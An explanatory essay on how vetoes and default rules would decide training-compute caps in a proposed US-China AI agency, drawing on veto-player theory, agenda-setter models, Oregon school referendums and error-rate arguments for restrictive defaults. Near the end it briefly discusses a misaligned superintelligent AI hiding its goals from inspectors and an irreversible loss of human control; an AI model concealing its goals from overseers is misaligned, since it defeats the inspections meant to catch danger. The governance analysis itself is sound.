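# Vetoes and defaults in an international AI agency: when a veto locks restrictions in and when it keeps them out

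## Vetoes, defaults and the idea of an AI agency

An international AI agency is a proposed body through which governments would jointly limit and inspect the training of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems. No government has set one up. Its designers would have to decide how it votes, and in particular whether the United States and China should each hold a *veto*, the power of one member to stop a decision that the others want. A veto only stops change, so what it protects depends on the rule that applies when the members fail to agree.

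In a hypothetical agency, two states each have a veto. State A opposes a cap on large training runs, the long computations that produce AI models from data, and state B wants one. If the founding treaty already contains the cap, A has to propose removing it, B refuses, and the cap stays. If the treaty contains no cap, B has to propose one, A refuses, and developers in both countries go on training models of any size. The states' preferences and the voting rule are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on whether the cap was in the treaty from the start.

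The *default* is the rule that applies if the members take no decision; formal theory calls it the reversion point. A *restrictive default* forbids or caps an activity until members agree otherwise, and a *permissive default* allows it until they agree to restrict it. *Tightening* a restriction makes it stricter, and *loosening* it weakens or removes it. When the cap came first, B's veto produced *entrenchment*, meaning the cap was hard to remove because removal needed the consent of B, who wanted to keep it.

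Entrenchment can also hurt B, because the veto rule that lets B block a looser cap also lets A block a tighter one. If B comes to think the cap is too high, perhaps because developers have learned to do more with the same computation, A can keep it where the founders set it.

Political scientists would call A and B *veto players*. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a veto player as an actor whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He was comparing presidential and parliamentary governments, and his veto players were presidents, legislative chambers and parties, but the definition carries over easily to states in a treaty body. "Status quo" can mean either the rule in force today or the rule that will apply if nobody acts, and the two sometimes differ.

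### What the agency would decide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty, with commentary, that would create such an agency. Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects AI far beyond human ability to threaten human survival. Their treaty would hold off the development of such AI for as long as the danger lasts, possibly for decades. It would set up an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, and a Coalition Technical Body under a Director-General.

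The central decision is to cap the computing used to train a model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training. They measure computing in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), the number of arithmetic steps in training. Their draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by twenty-four zeros) and further training of older models above 10²³. Runs below 10²² need no permission. They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At the same speed, those chips would need about two years to reach 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴, so the cap would be below what leading developers had already used.

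An agency can also rule on runs one at a time. A government would have to report any planned run between the two thresholds in advance, along with its code, its data and an estimate of the computing it would use. The run could start only after U.S. and Chinese inspectors at the facility had both approved it in writing. Either side could withhold approval or ask for changes.

If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour during a run, the technical body could order an emergency pause of that run, or of a whole class of runs, until it judged them safe to resume. Every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors, and the council would approve challenge inspections, which a state requests when it suspects a violation. Amendments to the treaty would take effect once all the council's members agreed. Other parties could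 recommend amendments, which the council would have to consider but need not adopt.

### A veto as the price of joining

The United States and China matter more to such a scheme than any other states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pause by both, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These figures are rough and date from 2025, but the argument would hold even if they were off by a good deal. Together the two powers would give an agency the weight to bring in most other states, and it could do little without either of them.

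This does not mean that the two should have vetoes, since they could join a body that decides by majority. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares four possible institutions for governing AI, sets out several ways in which states might share control of a joint AI project. Each state could cast one vote, with a simple majority deciding, or votes could also reflect financial contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. The paper predicts, however, that the United States would more likely keep the decisions and only notify or consult its partners. That forecast concerns allies. Rivals would dislike losing a vote even more, and neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a body in which the other simply decides.

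Some indirect evidence on this comes from official statements. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, found that the two governments disagreed about the role of multilateral bodies such as the United Nations in governing AI. They also read Vice President Vance's speech in Paris in February 2025 as a hint that the Trump administration might prefer to move away from multilateral governance. A government can be wary of the United Nations and still sign a treaty with one rival, so this casts more doubt on majority voting than on an agency as such. If neither power will join a body that can outvote it, the remaining option is a body in which each has a veto.

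Governments have traded vetoes for participation before. In 1945 the founders of the United Nations gave the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France permanent seats on the Security Council, which can order sanctions or military action, and gave each of them a veto over its substantive decisions. In *Reviving Article 109*, Sharei calls the veto "the price of their participation".

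The UN's founders could learn from the League of Nations, where every member held a veto. *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2024) counts up to 15 vetoes in the League's Council and 58 in its Assembly. The United States never joined because the treaty fell short of a two-thirds majority in the Senate, where opponents feared that it would override American sovereignty. Wartime leaders concluded that the League had given too many countries a veto and had included too few great powers. Holding a veto also did not keep every member in the League. Japan blocked a resolution condemning its invasion of Manchuria and then left anyway.

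James shows that the political leaders of all four drafting powers wanted a veto, contrary to the common account that Stalin forced it on reluctant Americans. They disagreed about whether a permanent member should have to abstain when it was itself a party to the dispute. Stalin rejected any such requirement. According to a memorandum of January 1945, Roosevelt worried about what might happen if a controversy with Mexico came before the Council and the United States had no vote. At Yalta the next month, the leaders agreed that a party to a dispute would abstain only in votes on its peaceful settlement, which left the veto intact for decisions on the use of force.

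Smaller states opposed the arrangement at the San Francisco conference that spring. Herbert Evatt of Australia could accept a veto over the use of force, since the great powers would do the fighting, but not a veto over discussion, and Stalin conceded that point. The great powers refused to give up the rest of the veto. Senator Tom Connally of Texas tore up a copy of the draft charter in front of the delegates to show them that defeating the veto would mean having no charter. The veto clause then passed in committee by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. It approved the Charter, which included one, by 89 votes to 2. The Senate was a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, and it would consent only to a body in which the United States was also a veto player.

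How much of this had to happen is open to dispute. Van der Merwe and Hadshar judge the veto close to inevitable in *Research note on the UN Charter*, a rough note based on some twenty hours' work, because the US Congress required one and the Soviet Union would have had to get one too. James stresses how much could have gone differently. For example, France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, and Roosevelt for a while wanted one for Brazil. The two accounts are more compatible than James's title suggests, since he concedes that the United Nations could not have been created without vetoes for the Americans, the Soviets and the British. If an AI agency came out of a similar bargain, American and Chinese vetoes would be very hard to avoid, but a third veto and the list of decisions subject to veto would be negotiable.

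A veto is hard to take back once granted. An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so each of the five can block the removal of its own veto. By Sharei's count, the five had cast 320 vetoes by the end of 2025, including 155 by the Soviet Union and Russia and 94 by the United States. Permanent members do sometimes change their minds about an amendment. When the General Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15, only one of the five voted in favour, yet all five ratified the change within twenty months. The change left their vetoes intact, which must have made ratification easier.

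The Security Council is a poor model for an AI agency in one respect. By default the Council imposes no sanctions, so a veto of a sanctions resolution protects the state the resolution targets. An AI agency's treaty could include a cap from the start, and an American or Chinese veto would then keep the cap in place.

### The default and the rule in force

A veto usually protects the status quo, because the rule in force today still applies tomorrow if nobody acts. A temporary rule expires if nobody acts, so a veto on extending it ends it. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General can change the FLOP thresholds immediately where delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it, and any council member can veto approval.

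Suppose the Director-General lowers the cap from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP. On day ten the lower cap is the rule in force, but the old cap is the default, because it returns on day thirty-one if the council cannot agree. A state that dislikes the emergency cap can withhold its consent and wait, without proposing anything or winning a vote. A veto therefore protects the old cap, even though the stricter one is in force on day ten.

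Expiry can also work in the opposite direction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies AI chips with a built-in processor that enforces rules the participating states can update. Each set of rules expires after a limited time, and if no replacement is in place, the chips revert to a stricter default. A state that wants to keep using its chips freely therefore has to keep reaching agreement with the others. Aarne and Petrie say that a veto for every major stakeholder may be desirable in such a system.

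An agency also need not have one default for everything. Each kind of decision has its own, and the founders can set them differently. With two veto-holding members, one refusal to agree has these results:

| Decision | Under a restrictive default | Under a permissive default |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training computation | The existing cap stays | Training stays uncapped |
| Approval of a single run | The run does not start | The run goes ahead |
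| Emergency pause | The run stays paused until both agree to resume | The run continues |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors go in unless both call it off | Inspectors stay out |

Amendments have no row of their own because their default is always the existing text, whatever that text contains.

The draft by Scher and colleagues combines a restrictive default for new runs with a permissive one for runs already under way. If China's inspectors withhold approval, a mid-sized American run cannot start. Once the run has started, the technical body may order a pause, but each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the pause clause makes no exception. The United States could therefore cancel the order. Each government could stop the other's run before it began but not afterwards, at least through the agency.

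## How the default decides whom a veto helps

A veto leaves the default in force, but two states with vetoes may still agree to changes that suit them both. Each state compares a proposal with what it would get if the talks failed, so the default determines which changes can pass. Political scientists have a simple model of this.

### Two states and a line of caps

Caps on training computation can be placed on a line from strict to loose, each labelled by its power of ten, so 24 stands for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 for one ten times looser. Each state has a preferred point on the line, and of any two caps it prefers the one nearer that point. Miller (2000) makes the same assumptions in *Veto Games* to analyse the American president's veto, and also assumes that each player knows what the others want.

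In a hypothetical agency, China prefers a cap of 25 and the United States prefers 29. A cap of 29 is in effect no cap, since it allows more than 30,000 times the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3. Both states have a veto, and the founding treaty set the cap at 24, which is the default.

China's preferred cap of 25 is one step from the default of 24, so China would accept any cap from 24 to 26. It likes 26 only as much as the default, but in the model a state accepts a cap when it is indifferent. The American preference of 29 is five steps from the default, so the United States would accept anything from 24 to 34. The overlap, from 24 to 26, is the *winset*, the set of outcomes that every veto player likes at least as much as the default. In general, a state with preferred point *p* facing a default *d* accepts everything between *d* and 2*p* − *d*, the point equally far away on the other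 side of *p*.

Tsebelis took the winset from the mathematical theory of voting and used its size to measure how easily a political system can change its rules. The larger the winset, the more alternatives can replace the existing rule, and if it contains only the default, no proposal can succeed. Each extra veto player shrinks the winset or leaves it unchanged. In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), he gives the European single market as an example. After the member governments adopted the Single European Act, which replaced unanimity with weighted majorities on many questions, hundreds of laws followed within five years.

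### The power of the proposer

The winset contains a range of possible caps, and which one is adopted depends on who makes the offer. A state that can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer will propose the cap in the winset that it likes best. China would propose 25, its own preferred cap, and the United States would agree. The United States would propose 26, the loosest cap that China would accept. The cap would therefore permit ten times as much computation if the United States made the offer.

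Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, showed that the proposer's power comes from the default. They studied local referendums on public spending. The usual theory held that competition between proposals would bring spending to the level preferred by the median voter, who is in the middle when voters are ranked by how much they want to spend. Romer and Rosenthal pointed out that officials often write the only proposal on the ballot, so voters can choose only between that proposal and the default, the spending level that applies if they reject it. If the default is bad enough, a majority will approve far more spending than it wants.

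In one of their examples, a highway department that likes to spend as much as it can proposes replacing an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the voters will approve. They also found that most voters may be better off if officials can levy some tax without a vote, because rejecting the proposal then no longer means losing the service altogether.

If the United States controls the proposals, setting the default further below the cap China wants makes the final cap looser. Suppose China prefers a cap of 25 but, hoping to be safe, insists on a founding cap of 23 instead of 24. If talks failed, the cap would be two steps from the one China prefers, so China would accept a cap as loose as 27. With a founding cap of 21 it would accept 29, so a default of 21 leads to no effective cap. China's best default is therefore 25, the cap it wants. This argument assumes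 that China would find 21 too strict. A state that wanted the strictest cap available would not be open to this pressure.

### Evidence from Oregon's schools

Romer and Rosenthal proposed to test their model on school budgets in Oregon. A school district there needed its voters' approval to spend more than a default amount set by law. The default was based on the district's spending in 1916, raised by 6 per cent a year. As a result, districts with similar needs in the 1970s had very different defaults, and for many the default was zero. Officials could not change the default. If competition set school budgets, the default should not have affected them. If the model was right, districts with a low default should have had larger budgets.

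Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, examined 111 Oregon school districts that voted on their budgets in 1971. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open, with a standard error of $39. Other things being equal, officials whose default fell just below that threshold proposed budgets 14.3 per cent higher than officials whose default was just above it. The average proposal was $957 per student. Voters in 69 districts approved the first proposal, and the other 42 districts needed two, three or four votes. Officials in 16 of those 42 put the same budget to the voters again. The threat of closure was real, because some districts had closed their schools for months after failed votes.

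Voters acted on what they believed the default to be. State aid averaged $229 per student, and a district kept it whether or not a budget passed, but voters behaved as if it did not exist. They thought rejecting a budget would leave the schools poorer than it actually would, which strengthened the officials' bargaining position. In an AI agency, a state could gain in the same way if its rival overestimated the harm of a failed negotiation.

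Above the threshold, a default 10 per cent higher went with proposals nearly 2 per cent higher, whereas the simplest version of the model, from 1978, predicts lower ones. A later version, in which officials are unsure who will vote, allows proposals to move in either direction. The study therefore supports the effect of threatened closure more firmly than the idea that every improvement in the default reduces the proposer's power.

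Oregon later changed the default, which allowed a more direct test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected a budget could still spend at least as much as in the previous year. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with something worse.

The effect of the default seems to depend on who makes the proposals. *Political Markets, Property-Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (1996) examined Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986 and found that large districts used low defaults to get more spending than the median voter wanted. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 districts in New York State and also found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted.

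Two nuclear powers differ from school officials and voters because China, unlike voters, could make a counteroffer. If the two sides traded offers, the final cap would probably fall somewhere between 25 and 26. China could also try to commit in advance to refusing anything looser than 25. If the United States believed this, its best offer would be 25, which it still prefers to 24. But if the United States offered, say, 25.5, China would gain by breaking its word, and the United States would know this.

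### When neither state can move the cap

Suppose instead that the agency begins with a default of 29 and everything else stays the same. The United States already has the cap it wants and will accept no other. China would accept any cap from 21 to 29. The only cap both states would accept is 29, so the cap cannot change, whichever state makes the proposal.

The preferences and vetoes are the same as before, but the default changes the result. Under a default of 24, the agency ends with a cap of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Under a default of 29, it ends with a cap of 10²⁹ FLOP, which is 1,000 times looser than the American proposal under the default of 24 and 10,000 times looser than the Chinese one.

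A default of 27 would also stay in place, because the United States, which prefers 29, would refuse to tighten it, and China, which prefers 25, would refuse to loosen it. A default is locked if and only if it lies between the two states' preferred points or exactly on one of them, so every default from 25 to 29 is locked here. The table gives the result for several defaults under these preferences.

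| Default | Caps both would accept | Result if China proposes | Result if the United States proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 21 to 29 | 25 | 29 |
| 23 | 23 to 27 | 25 | 27 |
| 24 | 24 to 26 | 25 | 26 |
| 25 | 25 only | 25 | 25 |
| 27 | 27 only | 27 | 27 |
| 29 | 29 only | 29 | 29 |

The range of locked defaults is as wide as the gap between the two preferences. If the United States preferred 26 instead of 29, only defaults from 25 to 26 would be locked.

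Within that stretch, the veto helps the state that prefers the default to the proposed change. At 25, the United States wants a looser cap, and its veto is useless because it can only block a stricter one, which nobody is proposing. China's veto keeps the cap in place. At 29, China's veto is useless. The same treaty power can therefore be very valuable to one member and useless to another.

The American federal budget shows this asymmetry. When Congress and the president fail to agree on an agency's annual funding in time, Congress normally passes a stopgap law. By long custom, this law funds the agency at last year's rate or the rate in the pending bill, whichever is lower. Kiewiet and McCubbins, in *Presidential Influence on Congressional Appropriations Decisions*, argued that this low default makes the veto useful only to a president who wants to spend less than Congress does. He can reject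 a generous bill and accept the stopgap. A president who wants more money for an agency would get even less by vetoing the bill, so he cannot credibly threaten to veto it.

Kiewiet and McCubbins tested the argument on 43 agencies over the fiscal years 1948 to 1979. When the president had asked for no more than Congress eventually gave, a 1 per cent higher request was associated with about 1 per cent more funding. When he had asked for more than Congress gave, the same increase was associated with only 0.46 per cent more. If the veto were the president's only influence, the second figure should be zero, but presidents can also use party resources and public opinion. The comparison is imperfect because Kiewiet and McCubbins inferred which side wanted to spend more from the same funding figures they were trying to explain, though they applied a statistical correction. The veto record also supports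 the argument, since presidents vetoed 18 appropriations bills in those years, none because it provided too little.

Farm price supports worked the opposite way. If Congress and the president failed to agree, supports would return to levels set in a 1938 law, far above those in force when Kiewiet and McCubbins wrote, so the veto helped only a president who wanted higher supports than Congress did. The president had the same constitutional power in both cases, but the default determined which presidents it helped.

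### Defaults that both states want to leave

A restrictive default prevents one state from loosening a cap alone, but it does not protect the cap when both states find it too strict, as they do at 24 in the example. They then loosen it together, and neither uses its veto. The model takes the states' preferences as given, so the result is the same if both have misjudged the danger.

In the opposite case, a permissive default need not be permanent. Suppose the agency starts at 29, and an accident persuades the United States that a cap of 27 would be better. The default is now too loose for both countries. The United States would accept anything from 25 to 29, and China anything from 21 to 29, so the winset runs from 25 to 29. If the United States proposes, the cap becomes 27. If China proposes, it becomes 25, which the United States would accept because 25 is no further from its preferred cap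 than 29 is. A modest change in the US position could therefore lead to a cap 10,000 times stricter than the default.

The same reasoning applies if the United States is the more cautious state. Suppose it prefers a cap of 25 and China prefers 29. With a default of 24, the cap becomes 25 if the United States proposes and 26 if China does. With a default of 29, China refuses every change. The restrictive default therefore helps the United States, and the permissive one helps China.

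Adding a third veto can change the result only if its holder has a more extreme preference than the other two. If Britain also had a veto and preferred 27, its veto would make no difference, because any change that both China and the United States accept is also acceptable to a state between them. Tsebelis calls such a veto player "absorbed". If Britain preferred 23, the locked stretch would run from 23 to 29, and the founding cap of 24 would stay in force even though China and the United States both wanted to loosen it.

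Whether it is good for a rule to be hard to change depends on the rule. Tsebelis argues that whether people want institutions that prevent change or allow it will depend on whether they like the status quo. He concedes that this seems trivial, but writes that he has "been surprised by how often people ignore this tautology." Stability is therefore an incomplete argument for giving the United States and China vetoes in an AI agency, because the vetoes could preserve either a cap or the absence of one, depending on the default.

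### How far the model can be trusted

The exact numbers depend on measuring distance in powers of ten. If China instead cared about the plain number of operations, its preferred cap of 10²⁵ would be 9 × 10²⁴ above a default of 10²⁴, and the loosest cap it would accept would be 1.9 × 10²⁵. The American proposal would then be less than twice China's preferred cap, rather than ten times as high. A state that feared catastrophe might also dislike a cap one step too loose much more than one a step too strict.

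The condition for a locked default rests on a weaker assumption. It requires only that each state likes a cap less the further the cap is above or below the one it prefers, and how much less doesn't matter.

States can also fail to reach an agreement that would suit both. Miller compares politicians who anticipate a veto with politicians who simply propose what they want most. If the United States did the latter under the default of 24, it would propose 29, China would refuse, and the cap would stay at 24, although both states prefer 25. The same could happen if each government misjudged what the other would accept, which is likely enough between rivals that keep their assessments of AI secret. The model also assumes a single vote. In a standing agency, China might refuse a cap of 26 because it would become the next default and, lying between the two states' preferences, would be locked in.

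The largest simplification is that the states bargain over a single issue. If they bargain over two, they may agree to change a default that would be locked if it were the only issue. Take the permissive default of 29, and suppose that the United States also wants China to export more rare-earth minerals, which are used in electronics. On a scale from 0 to 4, exports stand at 0, where China wants them, and the United States wants 4. Suppose too that both governments care equally about a step on either scale. The default leaves each state 4 steps from its ideal combination, measured in a straight line. A deal that sets the cap at 27 and exports at 2 leaves each about 2.8 steps away, so both gain, although they would not have agreed to change the cap alone.

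Kiewiet and McCubbins raise the same possibility for a president who agrees not to veto one kind of spending in return for more of another, and they expect such trades to be hard to enforce. They would be even harder to enforce between two rival governments, since either could take what it was promised and then break its own promise. Such a trade is safer for China if the cap and the exports begin on the same day, and safer still if the exports can stop as soon as the cap does.

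## The safety argument for a restrictive default

The bargaining model predicts which cap two states will settle on, but not whether that cap is wise. The safety case for writing a restriction into the founding treaty rests on a separate argument about mistakes, which has four premises.

1. Some AI systems could do irreversible harm.
2. Governments will sometimes misjudge which systems those are.
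3. Under a restrictive default with vetoes, a system runs only if every veto holder approves it. Under a permissive default, it runs if any state able to build it thinks it safe.
4. Running a dangerous system costs more than forbidding a safe one.

If all four hold, an agency should restrict by default, because its mistakes will then mostly be the less harmful kind. The argument is precautionary, since it supports a ban before anyone has proved a particular system dangerous.

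### Irreversible harm and poor tests

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of slowing AI development, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In its main scenario, a leading company runs a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe by developing at full speed from the point where AI automates software engineering to the point where AI outperforms top human experts at almost everything. That figure is a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has observed such a loss of control, so no measurement rules out a much lower figure.

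The argument can hold even if the chance of harm is much lower, as long as the harm is large enough, because it depends on the chance multiplied by the harm. This is also a weakness, because anyone who assumes a large enough harm can justify forbidding almost anything. An advocate of the restriction therefore has to defend some figure for the harm relative to the benefit.

The premise about misjudgment is easier to defend. Developers and governments test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, but passing is weak evidence of safety when the danger is rare. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), models when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the model, a system fails each test with a probability equal to its chance of causing a catastrophe, so a system with a one-in-five chance of catastrophe would pass four tests out of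 five on average. Bostrom assumed this rule and did not measure it, but real tests would have to be much better than those in the model before governments could stop worrying about error.

### All must approve, or any may proceed

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) point out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that people who evaluate projects accept some bad ones and reject some good ones, and that how an organisation combines their judgments affects which mistake it makes more often. In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, while in a polyarchy any one of several decision makers can go ahead with it alone. An inventor whom one firm turns down can try another, so good ideas usually find a backer, but many bad ones do too.

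Under a restrictive default, two states with vetoes act like a hierarchy, although neither outranks the other, because both must approve a system before it goes ahead. Under a permissive default they act like a polyarchy, because either can let a system go ahead by vetoing the restriction. Suppose the United States and China each misjudge 20 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Under the restrictive default, a dangerous system goes ahead only when both are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A safe system goes ahead only when both are right, which happens 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they block 36 per cent of safe systems.

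If either may proceed alone, the figures swap. The table adds the results for five states with the same error rate.

| Rule | Dangerous system goes ahead | Safe system does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, all must approve | 4% | 36% |
| Two states, any may proceed | 36% | 4% |
| Five states, all must approve | 0.03% | 67% |
| Five states, any may proceed | 67% | 0.03% |
| Five states, majority decides | 6% | 6% |

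The 20 per cent figure is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often governments would be wrong. Extra vetoes make the agency less likely to approve a dangerous system but much more likely to block a safe one. At a 20 per cent error rate, five veto holders would almost never let a dangerous system through, but they would block about two in three safe systems.

A majority vote among five reduces both errors. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats the level of consensus a committee should require as a trade-off between accepting bad projects and rejecting good ones. In the example, requiring all five to approve beats a majority vote only if the expected harm from dangerous systems is more than about eleven times the expected benefit of safe ones. But a majority vote is of little use to an agency that has two indispensable members, neither of whom will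 accept being outvoted.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed the permissive case with a slightly different model. Several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for the group, and each estimates the action's value with some random error. If the action is harmful, one agent who wrongly judges it beneficial is enough to make it happen. Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse.

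The risk that someone wrongly goes ahead grows with the number of agents who can act. Suppose the agents' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the true value of the action is one standard deviation below zero. A single agent would wrongly go ahead about 16 per cent of the time, and at least one of four would do so about half the time. "The Unilateralist's Curse" describes an imagined case in which twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and the twentieth does it anyway. The paper's real examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859.

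Under a permissive default for AI, companies as well as governments would decide what to build, so there would probably be more than two decision makers. If ten developers each had an independent 20 per cent chance of mistaking a dangerous system for a safe one, at least one would go ahead 89 per cent of the time. A restrictive default with two vetoes would allow the system only about 4 per cent of the time.

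Vetoes do not remove the curse, however. Bostrom and colleagues argue that the same problem arises in reverse whenever one member can block something good. Their example is the Norse god Baldr, who could have left the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. They recommend that each agent allow for the possibility that it is the outlier. When good and bad actions are equally common and equally large, each of two agents should act alone only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. By symmetry, each of two veto holders should block a system only if its estimate is more than 0.54 standard deviations below zero. States that followed this advice would veto somewhat less often than their own judgment suggested.

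Another objection is that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues concede this, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses the concession against them. They reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have deferred to authority too much for other reasons. For AI, a stronger reply is that the world recovered from those individuals' mistakes, so the historical record is weak evidence about an action the world might not survive.

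### When the restrictive default wins

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed system is dangerous, *H* the harm if a dangerous system goes ahead, and *B* the benefit if a safe one does. With two states and 20 per cent errors, the expected loss when both must approve is 0.04*pH* + 0.36(1 − *p*)*B*. When either may proceed, it is 0.36*pH* + 0.04(1 − *p*)*B*. Subtracting one from the other leaves 0.32*pH* on one side and 0.32(1 − *p*)*B* on the other, so the restrictive default wins when

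*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

If one system in ten is dangerous, blocking all of them by default is better on average only if a dangerous system would do more than nine times as much harm as a safe one would do good. If one in a hundred is dangerous, the harm must be more than 99 times the benefit.

The result does not depend on the error rate or the number of states. The condition is the same one under which forbidding every system would be better than allowing every system. Better tests therefore do not change which rule is better, but they narrow the gap between the two. Cutting the error rate from 20 to 5 per cent reduces the gap from 32 percentage points to 9.5.

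Those simplifications hold only when both kinds of error are equally common and the same states decide under both rules. If each of the two states wrongly approved 10 per cent of dangerous systems and wrongly refused 30 per cent of safe ones, the restrictive default would be better only if *pH* were more than 2.3 times (1 − *p*)*B*. If instead ten independent developers decided under the permissive default and two veto holders under the restrictive one, the restrictive default would be better once *pH* passed about 0.4 times (1 − *p*)*B*. Since more developers than governments are likely to make these choices, the difference in the number of deciders may matter more in practice than the difference in error rates, though ten fully independent judgments are too many to expect.

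The calculation also depends on the states making different mistakes. If both rely on the same evidence and read it the same way, they always reach the same decision. A dangerous system then goes ahead 20 per cent of the time and a safe one is blocked 20 per cent of the time, under either default. If they share their mistakes half the time, a dangerous system goes ahead 12 per cent of the time under the restrictive default and 28 per cent under the permissive one.

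The two states' inspectors are likely to make the same mistakes in the cases that matter most. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a misaligned superintelligent system, one with goals its makers did not intend, would probably understand its situation well enough to hide those goals. If it could hide them from American inspectors, it could probably hide them from Chinese inspectors too, and a second veto would then add little. The second veto helps more if each state designs its own tests and keeps its own experts. Sharing the raw results is still worthwhile, because it makes each state less likely to be wrong.

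### Vetoes for advantage

The argument so far has assumed that both states judge honestly. In the early years of the Security Council, the Soviet Union repeatedly vetoed the admission of new members to the United Nations. Bostrom and colleagues presume that some vetoes reflect national interest and that others may reflect a different view of the common good. Stated reasons do not settle which motive is behind a veto, because governments usually appeal to the common good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements and said the resolution would impede peace talks.

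In an AI agency, a state that was behind its rival would have an obvious reason to call the rival's next system dangerous. Suppose each state refuses approval 30 per cent of the time to gain an advantage, whatever the evidence, and otherwise judges as before. Each then approves a safe system 0.7 × 0.8 = 56 per cent of the time, so both approve it only 31 per cent of the time. The agency blocks 69 per cent of safe systems, up from 36 per cent, while the share of dangerous systems it approves falls only from 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

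Self-interest does the same damage under a permissive default, by leading states to build when they shouldn't. If each state builds 30 per cent of the time regardless of the evidence, because it fears falling behind, at least one of them builds a dangerous system 69 per cent of the time. The objection therefore weakens the case for vetoes only if states are more inclined to obstruct each other than to race. Between two powers that each want the most capable AI, racing seems at least as likely as obstruction.

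Leaders may also accept more risk than their citizens would. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. If the leaders of both states accepted that gamble, neither would use its veto.

How easily a state can obstruct depends on what the veto covers. If a state refuses to loosen a cap that binds both countries, it also keeps its own developers under that cap. If each state must approve the other's individual runs, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it can block a rival's run without directly restricting its own developers. The rival can retaliate, which may discourage both from obstructing or may lead them to refuse every run. The safety argument is therefore stronger for a general cap than for run-by-run approval.

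### The cost of waiting

The most serious objection is to the premise that wrong approval does more harm than wrong refusal, because refusal also leads to deaths. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligent medicine could prevent most of those deaths.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left, and that superintelligence would cut their yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years. Launching at once then increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. The break-even condition gives the same figure. Each person loses 40 years in a catastrophe (*H*) and gains 1,360 years from success (*B*), so the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit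 only when *p* is above 1,360/1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 per cent.

One of the two assumptions behind the 97 per cent is that only people now alive count. Bostrom notes that counting future generations can justify even very long delays if they reduce the risk of extinction, because *H* then includes everyone who would have lived later. In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not, all things considered, endorse counting only existing people, though he thinks the view deserves some weight. Haggstrom objects both to leaving out future people and to ignoring what living people want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying soon in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a thousand-year life. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. He also wants a solid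 majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Two governments with vetoes could not give that consent.

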